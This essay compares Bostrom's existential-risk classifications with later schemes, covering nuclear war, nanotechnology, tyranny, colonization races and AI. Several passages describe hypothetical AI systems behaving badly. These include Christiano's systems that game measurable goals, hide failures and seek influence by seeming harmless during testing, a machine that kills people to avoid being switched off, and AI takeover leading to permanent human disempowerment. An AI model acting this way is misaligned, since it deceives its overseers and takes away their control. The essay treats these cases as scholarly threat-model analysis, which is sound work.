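Bostrom thought a friendly superintelligence could serve as the singleton that prevents an evolutionary whimper and could also help against other risks. In the 2002 paper he recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, and he counted superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting. It could advise people on policy. It could also speed up work in nanotechnology so much that little time would pass between the first dangerous self-copying robots and a defence against them. Developing nanotechnology first would not have the same advantage, he argued, because it would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception was that nanotechnology would make uploading easier, which matters to anyone who thinks uploads are a better route to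 superintelligence than AI.

Bostrom's case for getting superintelligence early relies on the premise that humanity must face its dangers eventually. Let *s* be the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe when it arrives, and *n* the yearly chance of a catastrophe from something else until then. If superintelligence that goes well removes the other dangers, the chance of avoiding catastrophe with a wait of *t* years is (1 − *s*)(1 − *n*)ᵗ, which is highest with no wait.

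The conclusion changes if people can use the time to reduce *s*. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed in 2006 that the risk of human extinction was 0.1 per cent a year, a figure Bostrom mentions in a note. If *n* has that value, waiting fifty years lowers the chance of success by about a twentieth. If *s* is 20 per cent today, the wait is worthwhile provided that it brings *s* below about 16 per cent. In 2002 Bostrom did not discuss whether waiting would make superintelligence safer. The conclusions of his 2026 working paper on the timing of superintelligence depend largely on that question.

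### AI in the 2013 paper

In 2013 Bostrom gave no AI scenario under human extinction, but he named no other specific cause there either, which weakens the omission as evidence that his views had changed. He still worried about AI. He named machine intelligence among the technologies that appear to carry significant existential risk, and put machine superintelligence first in a list of subjects that researchers might neglect in favour of smaller, more familiar ones.

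Bostrom gives only two AI examples under the four classes. He lists unconscious machines as an unconsummated realization, citing the 2004 article, and competing machine intelligences as an ephemeral one. Both come from the evolutionary whimper. The Mindless Outsourcers could fit either subclass. Their realization is unconsummated if consciousness disappears before the uploads reach technological maturity, and ephemeral if it disappears afterwards, since there was value for a short time first.

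Bostrom did not mention the three AI shrieks again, but all three fit his definition of an unconsummated realization. The transcending upload, the flawed superintelligence and the small group with a superintelligence would each soon have mature technology but use it to achieve only a tiny part of what was possible.

### A superintelligence that kills everyone

In 2002, Bostrom listed a superintelligence that turns the solar system into a calculator as a bang, but the example does not fit his definition. He defined a bang as the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, and the superintelligence is intelligent, comes from Earth and survives. The example would fit if machines did not count as "life", or if he meant only humankind. But in a note on a machine that holds humanity back, he allows that a superintelligence might "itself count as some form of posthumanity", even though he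 defines posthumanity as a society of enhanced beings that people might become. If a superintelligence can count, the example is a shriek, because it is an extremely narrow form of posthumanity.

In the notes to the 2013 paper, Bostrom supplied most of what the older definitions lacked. His test of intelligence is the capacity to develop science, language and culture. A machine that can rebuild a solar system meets the science criterion, and although it may have no one else to talk to, it could make copies of itself. It probably does not need to be conscious to pass the test. Bostrom classed a future of unconscious machines as a flawed realization, not as the extinction of humanity, which suggests that he thought humanity in the broad sense could consist of such machines.

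The calculator is also technologically mature, because it could rapidly invent whatever it still lacks. "Humanity" has therefore reached maturity, so the outcome must be classed as a flawed realization rather than human extinction. The flaw is dismal because a calculator contains almost nothing of value. It is irremediable only if the machine's goals are counted as part of the flaw. The machine could change course at any moment, but it has no goal that would lead it to do so, and everyone who would have wanted the change is dead.

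This placement has an odd consequence. Bostrom treats extinction as a purely descriptive matter, but if a machine kills every human and takes over the solar system, whether an existential catastrophe has happened depends on a value judgment about how good the machine's future is. Somebody who valued only mathematics could agree that every human had died and still deny that this was an existential catastrophe.

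The strict reading of the 2013 definitions also makes estimates of extinction hard to compare. Bostrom cites an informal poll of experts, mainly academics, on global catastrophic risks. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by the end of the century was 19 per cent. Any of them who expected a machine to kill everyone would have included that case, but the strict reading classes it as flawed realization. The poll's figure is therefore not an estimate for Bostrom's human extinction class. For maxipok, the difference does not matter as long as the machine's future is worthless, since both classes are to be avoided.

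### Variations on the case

Small changes in what the machine does afterwards put the outcome in a different class. The placements below follow from the wording of the definitions, and only the one for the limited machine is close to something Bostrom wrote himself.

| What the machine does | 2002 class | 2013 class |
|---|---|---|
| kills everyone and fills space with something worthless | shriek, though the nearest entry is a bang | flawed realization |
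| kills everyone and breaks down before it matures | bang | human extinction |
| kills everyone, matures, finishes its task and switches itself off | bang | flawed realization |
| is too limited to mature, but holds humans back for good | crunch | permanent stagnation |
| could mature at will, keeps humans in a reserve and wastes the rest | shriek | flawed realization |
| kills everyone and has successors who flourish | no class | no class |

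An AI system might design a virus that kills everyone, then stop running a few weeks later when the power stations fail for lack of staff. No intelligent life would remain, so this would be human extinction in Bostrom's sense as well as the ordinary one. The same is true if the system keeps running but, like an automated weapons factory, was never capable of developing science or culture, because it would not be a continuation of humanity.

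If the calculator finishes its sum and switches itself off, no intelligent life is left. But Bostrom notes that humanity can die out without this being classed as human extinction if it has already achieved its "capability potential", as the machine had. A lifeless solar system can therefore be classed as human extinction or flawed realization, depending on what the machine could do before it stopped.

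A machine might instead let people live comfortably in a reserve where nothing ever changes. This is permanent stagnation only if the machine itself is far from maturity. A superintelligence that could quickly invent everything counts as mature even if it invents nothing, so the outcome is then a flawed realization. This classification closely matches the 2002 note, with maturity in place of posthumanity. It also leaves little room for AI to cause permanent stagnation by guarding people, since the machine must be strong enough to defeat every attempt at progress forever but not clever enough to make much progress itself.

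The classification also depends on what happens outside the reserve. If the superintelligence fills the galaxy with flourishing minds while the descendants of today's humans live on one planet and decide nothing, most of the possible value may still be realized, and that outcome would not be an existential catastrophe under the 2013 definitions.

### Successors that flourish

The hardest of these cases is Torres's "Problem of Bad Extinction", in which copies of an extremist's uploaded mind kill all humans and then live happily across the universe. Torres argues that the copies could remain fanatical despite being much more intelligent than people, citing Bostrom's own "orthogonality thesis", that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goals.

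Torres goes too far in adding that there would be no point in Friendly AI, the project of designing superintelligence that is safe for people, if bad extinction were not a problem. Friendly AI would still be needed to prevent the calculator scenario, and machines with badly chosen goals seem more likely to waste the universe than to flourish in it. But the example shows that the value of the future cannot be the only reason to object to extinction.

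In the 2013 *FAQ*, Bostrom judges the replacement of humans by machines on whether the new beings have far worse lives than humans. He describes a replacement that people carry out, whereas in Torres's case humans are its victims. But Bostrom's test gives the same answer in both cases, because it depends only on how well the successors live.

The *FAQ*'s test is also easier to pass than the one in the 2013 paper. A machine civilization whose members lived slightly better than people do now would pass the *FAQ*'s test. Under the 2013 paper's definition, it could still be a flawed realization if it stayed tiny or if its members were far less happy than they could have been.

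In the paper, Bostrom gives 10⁵² lives of ordinary length as a lower bound for a future in which minds run mainly on computers. If every life counts equally, as he assumes for simplicity, the deaths of eight billion people are less than one part in 10⁴² of that total. A successor civilization that did better than humans by even that fraction would make up for killing those eight billion people.

Bostrom does not draw this conclusion, and he offers moral grounds for resisting it. If a small genocide is wrong and a large one is no less wrong, then killing everyone is presumably wrong too, and people may have a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them. These are reasons against the killing, but they do not make the outcome an existential catastrophe by his definition. Someone who followed only maxipok would have to rate Torres's future as "OK", which is a good reason to treat maxipok as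 a rule of thumb, as Bostrom described it.

### Sudden and gradual AI catastrophes

In 2013 Bostrom stopped using speed to classify existential risks, but writers on AI have continued to discuss it. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano borrowed Bostrom's earlier terms in *What failure looks like*, a 2019 forum post that describes AI catastrophes ending in a "whimper" and in a "bang".

His whimper scenario starts from the fact that machine learning works best on goals people can measure quickly. A police force can use it to reduce reported crime more easily than to prevent crime. As the systems improve, they find ways to raise the numbers without serving the purpose behind them, such as hiding failures and suppressing complaints. For a while people notice and choose better measures. Eventually choosing measures also becomes too complicated for human reasoning, and people hand that job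 to systems that pursue measurable goals of their own. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, partly because people really are getting richer. By the time civilization spreads to the stars, human values have only a weak influence among many others.

In Christiano's "bang" scenario, the danger begins in training. Developers keep the systems that perform well, and a system that seeks influence for its own sake will perform well because doing so is a good way to gain more influence. Testing for systems that seem harmless then favours those that are best at seeming harmless. People eventually depend on automation so heavily that they could not recover if many systems failed together. During a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack, some systems go wrong and the disruption spreads. The influence-seeking systems then stop cooperating because they have more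 to gain from holding power after the collapse. Christiano also describes a bloodless version, in which military leaders give an order one day and find that nothing happens.

Neither of Christiano's endings matches the 2002 class with the same name. His bang may leave many people alive, and it leaves powerful AI systems running, so intelligent life does not go extinct. His whimper begins long before there is a posthuman civilization to decay. If the AI systems reach technological maturity and little of value survives, both endings are shrieks under the 2002 definitions and flawed realizations under the 2013 ones. It is uncertain whether so little would survive in the whimper, because human values might still shape a tenth of a very large future even as a weak force among many.

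In the whimper, people have years to act but cannot agree that they need to, whereas in the bang they have no chance to correct anything afterwards. This difference matters a great deal to anyone planning a defence, but it is not part of the 2013 classes.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) uses the same contrast to distinguish two hypotheses. On the "decisive" hypothesis, AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The usual argument for this combines the orthogonality thesis with "instrumental convergence", the idea that many different goals give a system the same reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. For example, a machine told to make paperclips might kill people to stop them from switching it off. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI interact and weaken society until a further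 shock causes an irreversible collapse.

She illustrates the accumulative path with a thought experiment set in 2040. Personalized propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, networks of hacked household devices attack power grids, private laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to manage. The scenario shows how these problems could combine, but it provides no evidence of how likely that is.

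Kasirzadeh treats Bostrom as representative of the decisive view and quotes his 2002 entry on badly programmed superintelligence. But the 2002 paper also includes a gradual AI catastrophe, the evolutionary whimper. In her account, unlike his, the decline begins with familiar social harms and can finish before anything like a posthuman world exists. If people survive the collapse but never rebuild, the outcome is a crunch in the 2002 scheme and an unrecovered collapse, a form of permanent stagnation, in the 2013 one. If the final shock kills everyone, it is a bang, however slowly the danger built up.

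The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, holds that a true existential catastrophe must be a single decisive moment, "the point where we failed". The accumulative hypothesis may be compatible with this. If society eventually becomes so fragile that collapse is certain, the decisive moment could be when it reaches that point, even if nobody notices and the collapse comes years later. The disagreement would then be about whether the decisive moment has to be recognizable when it happens.

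Kasirzadeh avoids the problem of successors by defining the risk in terms of "humanity", meaning human beings, rather than Bostrom's wider group. She does so because most discussion of AI concerns what happens to people. (She describes his definition as covering all sentient beings, which is not quite right, since he refers to intelligent life from Earth.) Under her definition, a machine that killed everyone would cause the extinction of humanity, whatever it did next.

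Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the same choice in a classification of AI catastrophes that they published in October. It has three endpoints:

- Human extinction: no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive.
- Irreversible civilizational collapse: the capacity needed for a viable human civilization is lost for good, though people may survive.
- Permanent human disempowerment: humanity loses meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilization, along with any realistic way to regain it, possibly while remaining prosperous.

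They treat extinction as existential because they assume it would also destroy humanity's future prospects. They write that anyone who thinks successors could preserve those prospects would have to define what counts as continuity and revise the classes. This makes the assumption explicit but doesn't solve Torres's problem.

Disempowerment has no class of its own in Bostrom's scheme. Sienicki and Sienicki describe one route to it, in which people hand over decisions one by one because AI systems make them better or more cheaply. Each step may be sensible, but together they weaken the institutions through which people could object or change their minds. Leaders might keep formal authority that no longer has any effect. Dependence on AI becomes disempowerment only if people permanently lose the ability to take back control.

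Under the 2013 definitions, the people in the comfortable reserve may not have suffered an existential catastrophe if the machines around them use the universe very well. Under the 2026 classification, they are permanently disempowered, and their loss is existential if it drastically curtails humanity's potential. The two approaches differ on whether human control is part of what makes a future good or only a means to a good future. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that the 2026 classification requires a judgement about which forms of influence matter.

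Their endpoints can also overlap, because human extinction ends human influence too. Adding the three probabilities would therefore count some futures twice. Sienicki and Sienicki take the probability that at least one endpoint occurs, and split it according to whether a civilization-scale AI disaster happens on the way. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of such a disaster, and a 30 per cent chance that at least one endpoint follows it. The disaster route then contributes 3 per cent. If there is also a 2 per cent chance of reaching an endpoint without a disaster, for example through gradual delegation, the total is 5 per cent, and an estimate based only on disasters would leave out two-fifths of it.

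## Where nuclear war, nanotechnology, tyranny and other risks were placed

Most of the dangers Bostrom named in 2002 reappear in his 2013 writing, but by then he had stopped sorting dangers into classes. The table shows where each one ended up. Some of the 2013 placements are based on his passing remarks, and those marked "inferred" follow only from his definitions.

| Danger | 2002 | 2013 | Main change |
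|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | bang, ranked second; crunch if survivors never rebuild | permanent stagnation if survivors never rebuild; flawed realization if mature powers fight; human extinction (inferred) | weight fell |
| Nanotechnology weapons | bang, ranked first | human extinction (inferred) | label |
| Nanotechnology accident | bang, ranked sixth | human extinction (inferred) | no longer named |
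| Engineered disease | bang, ranked fifth | human extinction (inferred) | weight rose |
| Natural disease | bang, ranked ninth | human extinction (inferred) | label |
| Asteroid or comet | bang, ranked tenth | human extinction | label |
| Runaway warming | bang, ranked eleventh | human extinction (inferred) | label |
| Repressive world government | crunch and shriek | permanent stagnation; flawed realization | weight rose |
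| Resource depletion, "dysgenic" pressures | crunches | possible reasons why a collapse would be permanent | weight fell |
| Simulation shutdown | bang, ranked third | subsequent ruination; human extinction if it comes before maturity (inferred) | class |
| Hostile aliens | whimper | subsequent ruination; human extinction if they come before maturity (inferred) | class |
| Colonization race | whimper | flawed realization (ephemeral) | label |

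### Nuclear war

Bostrom gave four reasons for listing nuclear holocaust among the bangs. A war counts as an existential risk as long as nobody can be sure that humanity would survive it. Scientists poorly understood the climatic effects, which could include a nuclear winter. New arms races could lead to larger arsenals than those of the Cold War, since the world had about two thousand tons of plutonium, some ten times the amount in warheads. Finally, civilization might collapse even if some people survived the war, and Bostrom was unsure whether humans in stone-age conditions would be harder to wipe out than other animals.

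By 2006 Bostrom was less worried about existing nuclear arsenals. In *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?*, a two-page article for the World Economic Forum, he judged that current stockpiles were probably too small to cause extinction even in an all-out war, though future arms races might produce much larger ones. In the 2007 draft of *The Future of Humanity*, he gave war between Russia and the United States as an example of a catastrophe unlikely to end the species. If people could rebuild afterwards, such a collapse would be "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". He added that, morally, people should perhaps regard both collapse and extinction as unimaginably bad.

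Bostrom had changed his mind about how deadly a nuclear war would be, which is a separate question from how likely one is. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) separated the two in its informal poll of participants at an Oxford conference, the same poll that produced the 19 per cent median for human extinction. The median estimates for nuclear wars before 2100 were a 30 per cent chance of killing at least a million people, 10 per cent of killing at least a billion and 1 per cent of killing everyone.

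In 2013 Bostrom wrote that global thermonuclear war might bring about a complete collapse, but that one might expect survivors to rebuild eventually. Counting such a war as a cause of permanent stagnation therefore requires explaining why survivors would never rebuild. Without that explanation, even a war that killed most of humanity would leave an "OK outcome" under maxipok.

### Nanotechnology

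Two of the eleven bangs involved molecular nanotechnology, the still hypothetical construction of machines with atomic precision. Bostrom ranked its deliberate misuse above every other bang. He imagined bacteria-sized robots that copy themselves and feed on dirt or other organic matter. Once released, they could destroy the biosphere by eating it, poisoning it, burning it or blocking out the sunlight. He thought the robots would be considerably easier to develop than a defence against them, so for a time safety would depend on keeping the technology out of the wrong hands. That would be harder than with nuclear weapons, because a builder would need neither rare isotopes nor a large factory. Even a working defence might not be enough, since states with nanotechnology could start an arms race in which each side had an incentive to strike first.

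Bostrom ranked accidental misuse of nanotechnology, or "gray goo", five places below deliberate misuse. Engineers could avoid building robots that copy themselves, make the robots depend on a chemical that does not exist in the wild, or design them to stop working if they mutate. He doubted that armed forces would always accept such limits. States could in principle have used nuclear technology only for peaceful reactors, but they built large arsenals and kept them on hair-trigger alert.

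In the 2002 paper, Bostrom also argued that if dangerous self-replicating nanomachines were about to become easy to build and a country refused to accept controls, other states might have to use force against it before it had attacked anyone.

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom still thought nanotechnology might produce weapons far more destructive than hydrogen bombs or biological agents, though he noted no consensus on whether the technology was feasible. He reported that Drexler, whose books had made the danger well known, was more concerned about its use to control and oppress populations than about it directly causing extinction. Under the 2013 definitions, permanent oppression of that kind would count as stagnation or flawed realization.

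Participants in the 2008 survey gave nanotechnology weapons a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction by 2100 and nanotechnology accidents 0.5 per cent, the same order as in 2002. In 2013 Bostrom listed molecular nanotechnology, advanced biotechnology and machine intelligence as technologies that appear to carry significant existential risk, but he did not mention gray goo. He also mentioned nanotechnology as a tool a mature civilization might use to enhance human biology.

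### Disease, asteroids and warming

The fifth bang was a virus that a tyrant, terrorist or "lunatic" might design to spread widely before it killed. As evidence that this was plausible, Bostrom cited Australian researchers who, while trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice, accidentally produced a mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. They published the work openly, and Bostrom found it hard to see how anyone could contain such information. He listed natural disease separately, as the ninth bang.

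In the 2007 draft, Bostrom pointed out that even a pandemic that killed everyone it infected might not end the species, because some groups might quarantine themselves in time. Participants in the following year's survey seem to have made a similar distinction between killing many people and killing everyone. They gave a natural pandemic a 60 per cent chance of killing a million people and an engineered one a 30 per cent chance, but they put the chance of extinction at 0.05 per cent for the natural pandemic and 2 per cent for the engineered one.

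Engineered disease stayed among Bostrom's main concerns in 2013, but natural disease and asteroids did not. He reasoned that humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, an argument he had made with some reservations in 2002. Asteroids became his example of a small risk that people can reduce now. A single country with a space industry could build a defence, whereas reducing some other risks requires every state to cooperate. Bostrom feared that research money would go to such minor risks because established disciplines already had the methods to study them.

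Runaway warming came last among the bangs. In 2002 Bostrom meant a self-reinforcing process like the one that may have heated Venus to about 450 °C, and hoped technology could counteract it in time. *The Future of Humanity* considered ordinary warming instead. It compared the Stern Review's estimate of the damage, equivalent to a permanent loss of 5 to 20 per cent of consumption per head, with the roughly 860 per cent growth in world output per head over the twentieth century. After another century of growth at that rate, a 20 per cent loss would still leave people more than seven times as rich. This comparison has little bearing on runaway warming, the only kind Bostrom had classed as a bang.

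### World government and surveillance

World government was the clearest example in 2002 of a danger that Bostrom placed in two classes, crunches and shrieks. A crunch could result if a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement took over the world and used surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt. Bostrom gave Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as a familiar example. He added that progress could also stop without a world government, as it had for long periods in many places. A shriek could result from an intolerant regime in a posthuman world, perhaps one run by the small group that controlled the first superintelligence.

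The old names were easy to mix up. In the 2006 article, Bostrom described a totalitarian world government that bans human enhancement as one way the world might end in a whimper. By his own definitions it was a crunch, because humanity never reaches posthumanity. The 2013 scheme keeps the division but moves the boundary to technological maturity. A regime that keeps technology below that level causes permanent stagnation, and a repressive regime with mature technology causes a flawed realization.

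The economist Bryan Caplan, who wrote the chapter on totalitarianism in Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 book, gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He repeated the estimate on the blog site Econlib (2008). It includes regimes that fall after a thousand years, which would leave most of the future open, so it is not quite an estimate of existential risk. On Bostrom's 2013 grid, a regime that fell after a thousand years would be crushing in severity but only trans-generational in scope.

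In draft conclusions on Econlib (2005), Caplan argued that a totalitarian state lasts only if its next leaders remain committed to the system. While free countries exist, the regime must either let potential successors learn from them, which weakens their faith in the system, or fall dangerously behind. A world government would not face this dilemma because there would be no other countries. Caplan therefore thought that people who turned to world government for protection from global catastrophes might be creating a greater danger.

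This conflicts with part of Bostrom's advice in 2002. He recommended developing surveillance as vigorously as possible to make regulation of dangerous technologies easier to enforce. He also suggested a singleton, possibly a democratic world government, as protection against an evolutionary whimper. He acknowledged in a note that dictators could use surveillance too, and favoured arrangements that let citizens also watch the authorities.

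By 2013 Bostrom gave the danger of tyranny more weight. He wrote that some future threats might require each state to monitor every significant group or individual in its territory. But he also wrote that, without adequate safeguards, global coordination strong enough to watch the whole population or censor information indefinitely would create "its own very significant existential risks", such as stagnation and flawed realization under a repressive regime. He also warned that politicians could use speculative threats to justify oppressive security agencies.

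Suppose universal monitoring would cut the chance of extinction from 5 to 1 per cent but raise the chance of permanent tyranny by 6 percentage points. A planner who counted only extinction would accept the monitoring, while one who followed maxipok and counted all four classes would refuse it.

Bostrom has since argued that comprehensive surveillance and global governance would protect against many dangers, and that how strong a reason this is to adopt them depends on how likely it is that some future invention would devastate civilization as it is now organized. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, quoted the passage and pointed out that Bostrom went on to discuss the drawbacks. *Stable totalitarianism*, another post on the forum, ranks permanent tyranny below the most pressing problems because it would take several unlikely steps.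 A regime would first have to dominate much of the world, and then entrench itself against everything that has brought down earlier regimes.

The 2008 survey did not ask about tyranny, but several participants added it. Bostrom discussed the same conference in EarthSky's *Global catastrophic risks discussed by experts*, where he ranked despotism, nuclear proliferation and pandemics high among near- to mid-term catastrophes. In 2013 he listed totalitarianism among five research areas that he considered far more important than the smaller risks that might crowd them out.

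### Resource depletion and "dysgenic" pressures

In 2002 Bostrom listed resource depletion first among the crunches, mainly as an obstacle to rebuilding after some other disaster. He noted that surviving records of past technology could make rebuilding easier. By 2013 he mentioned only the destruction of a "critical resource for recovery", as one reason a collapse might be permanent. In the *FAQ*, he cited the Club of Rome, whose 1972 report predicted economic collapse as resources ran out, as a possible example of overconfident forecasting that appeared scientific.

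The third crunch, "dysgenic" pressures, began from the premise that an advanced society needs enough intellectually talented people. Bostrom wrote that in some places intellectual achievement seemed to go with having fewer children, and that if this selection continued for a very long time, humans might become more fertile and less intelligent. But he also gave reasons to doubt this risk. IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous century, though researchers had not settled whether this reflected real gains in important abilities. Genetic engineering might soon let parents choose traits linked to intellectual capacity. Most importantly, humans evolve so slowly that other developments would make the issue irrelevant first.

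In 2013 Bostrom dropped the entry. All that remains is a clause in a note that gives irreversible degeneration of the human gene pool as another conceivable reason why humanity might not recover from a collapse. The clause does not mention intelligence or birth rates, and it could equally apply to inbreeding among a small number of survivors.

### Simulators, aliens and the colonization race

In 2002 Bostrom ranked the shutdown of a simulation we live in third among the bangs, ahead of superintelligence and engineered disease. He expected readers to find this frivolous, but thought it would be dishonest to leave the possibility out while the argument for it remained unrefuted. In 2013 he listed risks related to the simulation hypothesis among five neglected research areas. He also counted simulators among the hostile outsiders who might cause subsequent ruination. That class covers only disasters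 after humanity reaches technological maturity, so simulators who ended the world this century would cause human extinction instead, and an alien conquest before maturity would also fall outside the class.

The colonization race can occur without an outside enemy. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) modelled colonists who send "seeds" to distant stars, where they grow into colonies that send out more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights in places that no one has reached. Colonists who prefer to stay and use what they have fall behind, and only those with the highest sustainable average speed remain near the front. This "selection effect", as Hanson called it, eventually determines how colonists at the frontier behave.

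Bostrom took the worst case from this model, describing in the 2006 article robotic probes that use up the cosmos's resources just to copy themselves. In 2002 he treated the race as related to the evolutionary whimper, and in 2013 as an example of ephemeral realization. Under either scheme it is an existential catastrophe only if the racers waste nearly everything, and that is open to dispute.

A 2012 post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium describes two neighbouring civilizations that start to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with rich, happy lives, and the Locusts care only about expanding as fast as possible. If the Eudaimonians had to slow down to pursue their aims, even a small difference in speed would greatly reduce the territory they reached first. If they started 100,000 light years from the Locusts, whose frontier moved 1 per cent faster,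 they would be first to reach only a region about 5 million light years in radius, ignoring the expansion of space. The reachable universe has a radius of roughly 15 billion light years. But the Eudaimonians might not have to slow down, because each colony could launch its seeds first and use whatever was left for happy lives.

The outcome then depends on how much the seeds use up. *Space races*, a later paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts Hanson's model with one based on long-range colonization. Colonists in Hanson's model make short hops, so there are many generations in which competition can push them to spend more and more on settlement. The long-range model has few generations and uses limited resources, but it does not optimize for speed, and competing settlers might choose differently.

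Coordination could prevent the waste in either case. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argued that the behaviour of humanity's descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate "during a crucial era". Bostrom held a similar view of the period leading up to technological maturity.

### From dangers to outcomes

Once Bostrom no longer listed dangers under the classes, he did not have to find a place for each one, and a single danger could contribute to several classes. If every catastrophe has one main cause, the probability of a class is

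P(class) = Σ P(danger) × P(class | danger),

with the sum taken over all dangers. For example, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear war that kills at least a billion people. If one such war in ten would kill everyone, and one in fifty would leave survivors who never rebuild, the war adds 1 percentage point to human extinction and 0.2 to permanent stagnation. Nobody has to decide whether nuclear war is "really" a bang or a crunch.

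The second factor in the formula varies widely. Dividing the median answers that Sandberg and Bostrom collected gives a rough idea of how often participants thought a disaster that killed a billion people would kill everyone: about one time in a hundred for natural pandemics, one in ten for nuclear wars, one in five for engineered pandemics, and one in two for nanotechnology weapons. (The ratios are only suggestive, since no individual participant need have held both median views.)

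When Bostrom stopped listing dangers under the classes, he gave up a useful ranking that people could compare with other opinions. Six of his 2002 bangs also appear in the 2008 survey. The participants' median estimates of extinction risk put them in nearly the same order, except that nuclear war falls from second place to fourth, behind superintelligence and engineered pandemics. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Bostrom organized the conference and many participants may have known his paper. But the difference over nuclear war matches the change in his own view.

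He did publish a list of dangers in 2013, outside the classification. In the *FAQ*, Bostrom named advanced synthetic biology, nanotechnology weapons and machine superintelligence as apparently significant existential risks that might arise later this century. In a second group, where he wrote only that there "might also be" significant risk, he put:

- future "dystopian evolutionary scenarios"
- simulation shutdown
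- races to colonize space
- arms races with nuclear weapons
- climate change and other damage to the environment
- human enhancement, if people use it unwisely
- technologies and practices that could help a totalitarian regime to rule the world permanently

He added that some of the biggest risks might still be undiscovered. Human enhancement did not have its own entry in 2002. Asteroids and natural disease did, but they are missing from both groups.

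The only probability Bostrom gave was for existential risk as a whole, which he reported that people who had examined the subject typically estimated at 10 to 20 per cent for this century. He said the true figure might be substantially higher or lower, and he did not divide it among the dangers or the classes. In 2013 he was more confident about the danger from engineered pathogens than about the danger from nuclear arms races, but he did not say how much more confident, or whether he thought permanent tyranny was more likely than either.

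## Later definitions and classifications

Bostrom's 2013 classes never fully replaced those of 2002. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry, which also appears on the discussion site LessWrong, still used the 2002 classes in 2025 and 2026. A footnote attributes them to a paper by Bostrom "forthcoming" in *Global Policy*, the journal that published his new classes in 2013. Beard and Torres also listed the 2002 classes when they described Bostrom's classification in 2024.

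Several writers who wanted something better began with the definition of existential catastrophe, since unclear cases there become unclear cases in every class.

### Catastrophe as a loss of expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, describe a case that Bostrom's definition does not clearly settle, in which a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. If this is not an existential catastrophe, the term leaves out an outcome that people have the same reasons to prevent. But if it is one, and humanity later escapes, the "permanent" loss was only temporary. They attribute the problem to the assumption that humanity either has its potential or has lost it. A regime that is hard to escape reduces potential without eliminating it.

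They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. "Value" means whatever people care about, so this definition, like Bostrom's, depends on a value judgement.

In an invented example, a flourishing future is worth 100 and immediate extinction 0. Humanity has an 80 per cent chance of flourishing and otherwise goes extinct, so the expected value is 80. A regime then takes over. If it lasts, the future is worth only 2. There is a 5 per cent chance that rebels will overthrow it and restore the earlier prospects, so the expected value after the takeover is 0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 2 = 5.9.

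| Event | Expected value before | After | Verdict on the 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| the regime takes over | 80 | 5.9 | existential catastrophe (93 per cent lost) |
| the last chance of escape disappears | 5.9 | 2 | another existential catastrophe (66 per cent of the remainder lost) |
| instead, the rebels succeed | 5.9 | 80 | the opposite of a catastrophe |

The takeover counts as a catastrophe whatever happens later, which is useful to anyone deciding whether to resist it. But it counts as permanent stagnation only if the rebels never win.

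The result still depends on how large a "large fraction" is. With a chance of escape *q*, the expected value under the regime is 2 + 78*q*. If a catastrophe must destroy 90 per cent of the expected value, the takeover qualifies only when *q* is below about 8 per cent. If 50 per cent is enough, it qualifies when *q* is up to about 49 per cent. The definition can also miss a gradual disaster. Ten events that each destroy 30 per cent of the remaining expected value leave less than 3 per cent of it, though each alone might not count as a catastrophe.

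Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly increases expected value an "existential eucatastrophe", adapting J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. The origin of life was probably one. They call the chance of such an event "existential hope". Bostrom's scheme compares humanity with the best it could achieve, so missing such an opportunity counts as a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord find it more natural to describe a planet where life never began as a missed eucatastrophe than as a catastrophe lasting billions of years.

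They also recommend saying "extinction risk" whenever that is what one means, because everybody understands it.

### Ord's three outcomes

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord goes back to "potential", defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He sorts catastrophes by which aspects of the future become fixed. The outcome can be a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilization (unrecoverable collapse), or a world where civilization survives in a terrible form with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia).

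Ord divides dystopias according to who wants them. In an undesired dystopia, hardly anyone wants the world they live in, but people cannot coordinate to change it. In an enforced dystopia, a small group imposes its wishes on everyone else. In a desired dystopia, people want their world but are mistaken about its worth. Bostrom's evolutionary whimper, in which competition destroys what everyone values, would be undesired. His repressive world regime would be enforced, and the unwise wish in his genie example would lead to a desired dystopia.

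Ord's scheme does not depend on technological maturity, so several outcomes belong in different categories than in Bostrom's. The placements below follow from the wording of the two schemes.

| Outcome | Bostrom's 2013 class | Ord's class |
|---|---|---|
| humanity dies out before maturity | human extinction | extinction |
| civilization falls and never recovers | permanent stagnation | unrecoverable collapse |
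| civilization keeps falling and recovering | permanent stagnation | none that clearly fits |
| progress stops for good and life is miserable | permanent stagnation | unrecoverable dystopia |
| progress stops for good and life is pleasant | permanent stagnation | unrecoverable dystopia, if so much is lost that the world counts as terrible |
| people use mature technology very badly for ever | flawed realization | unrecoverable dystopia |
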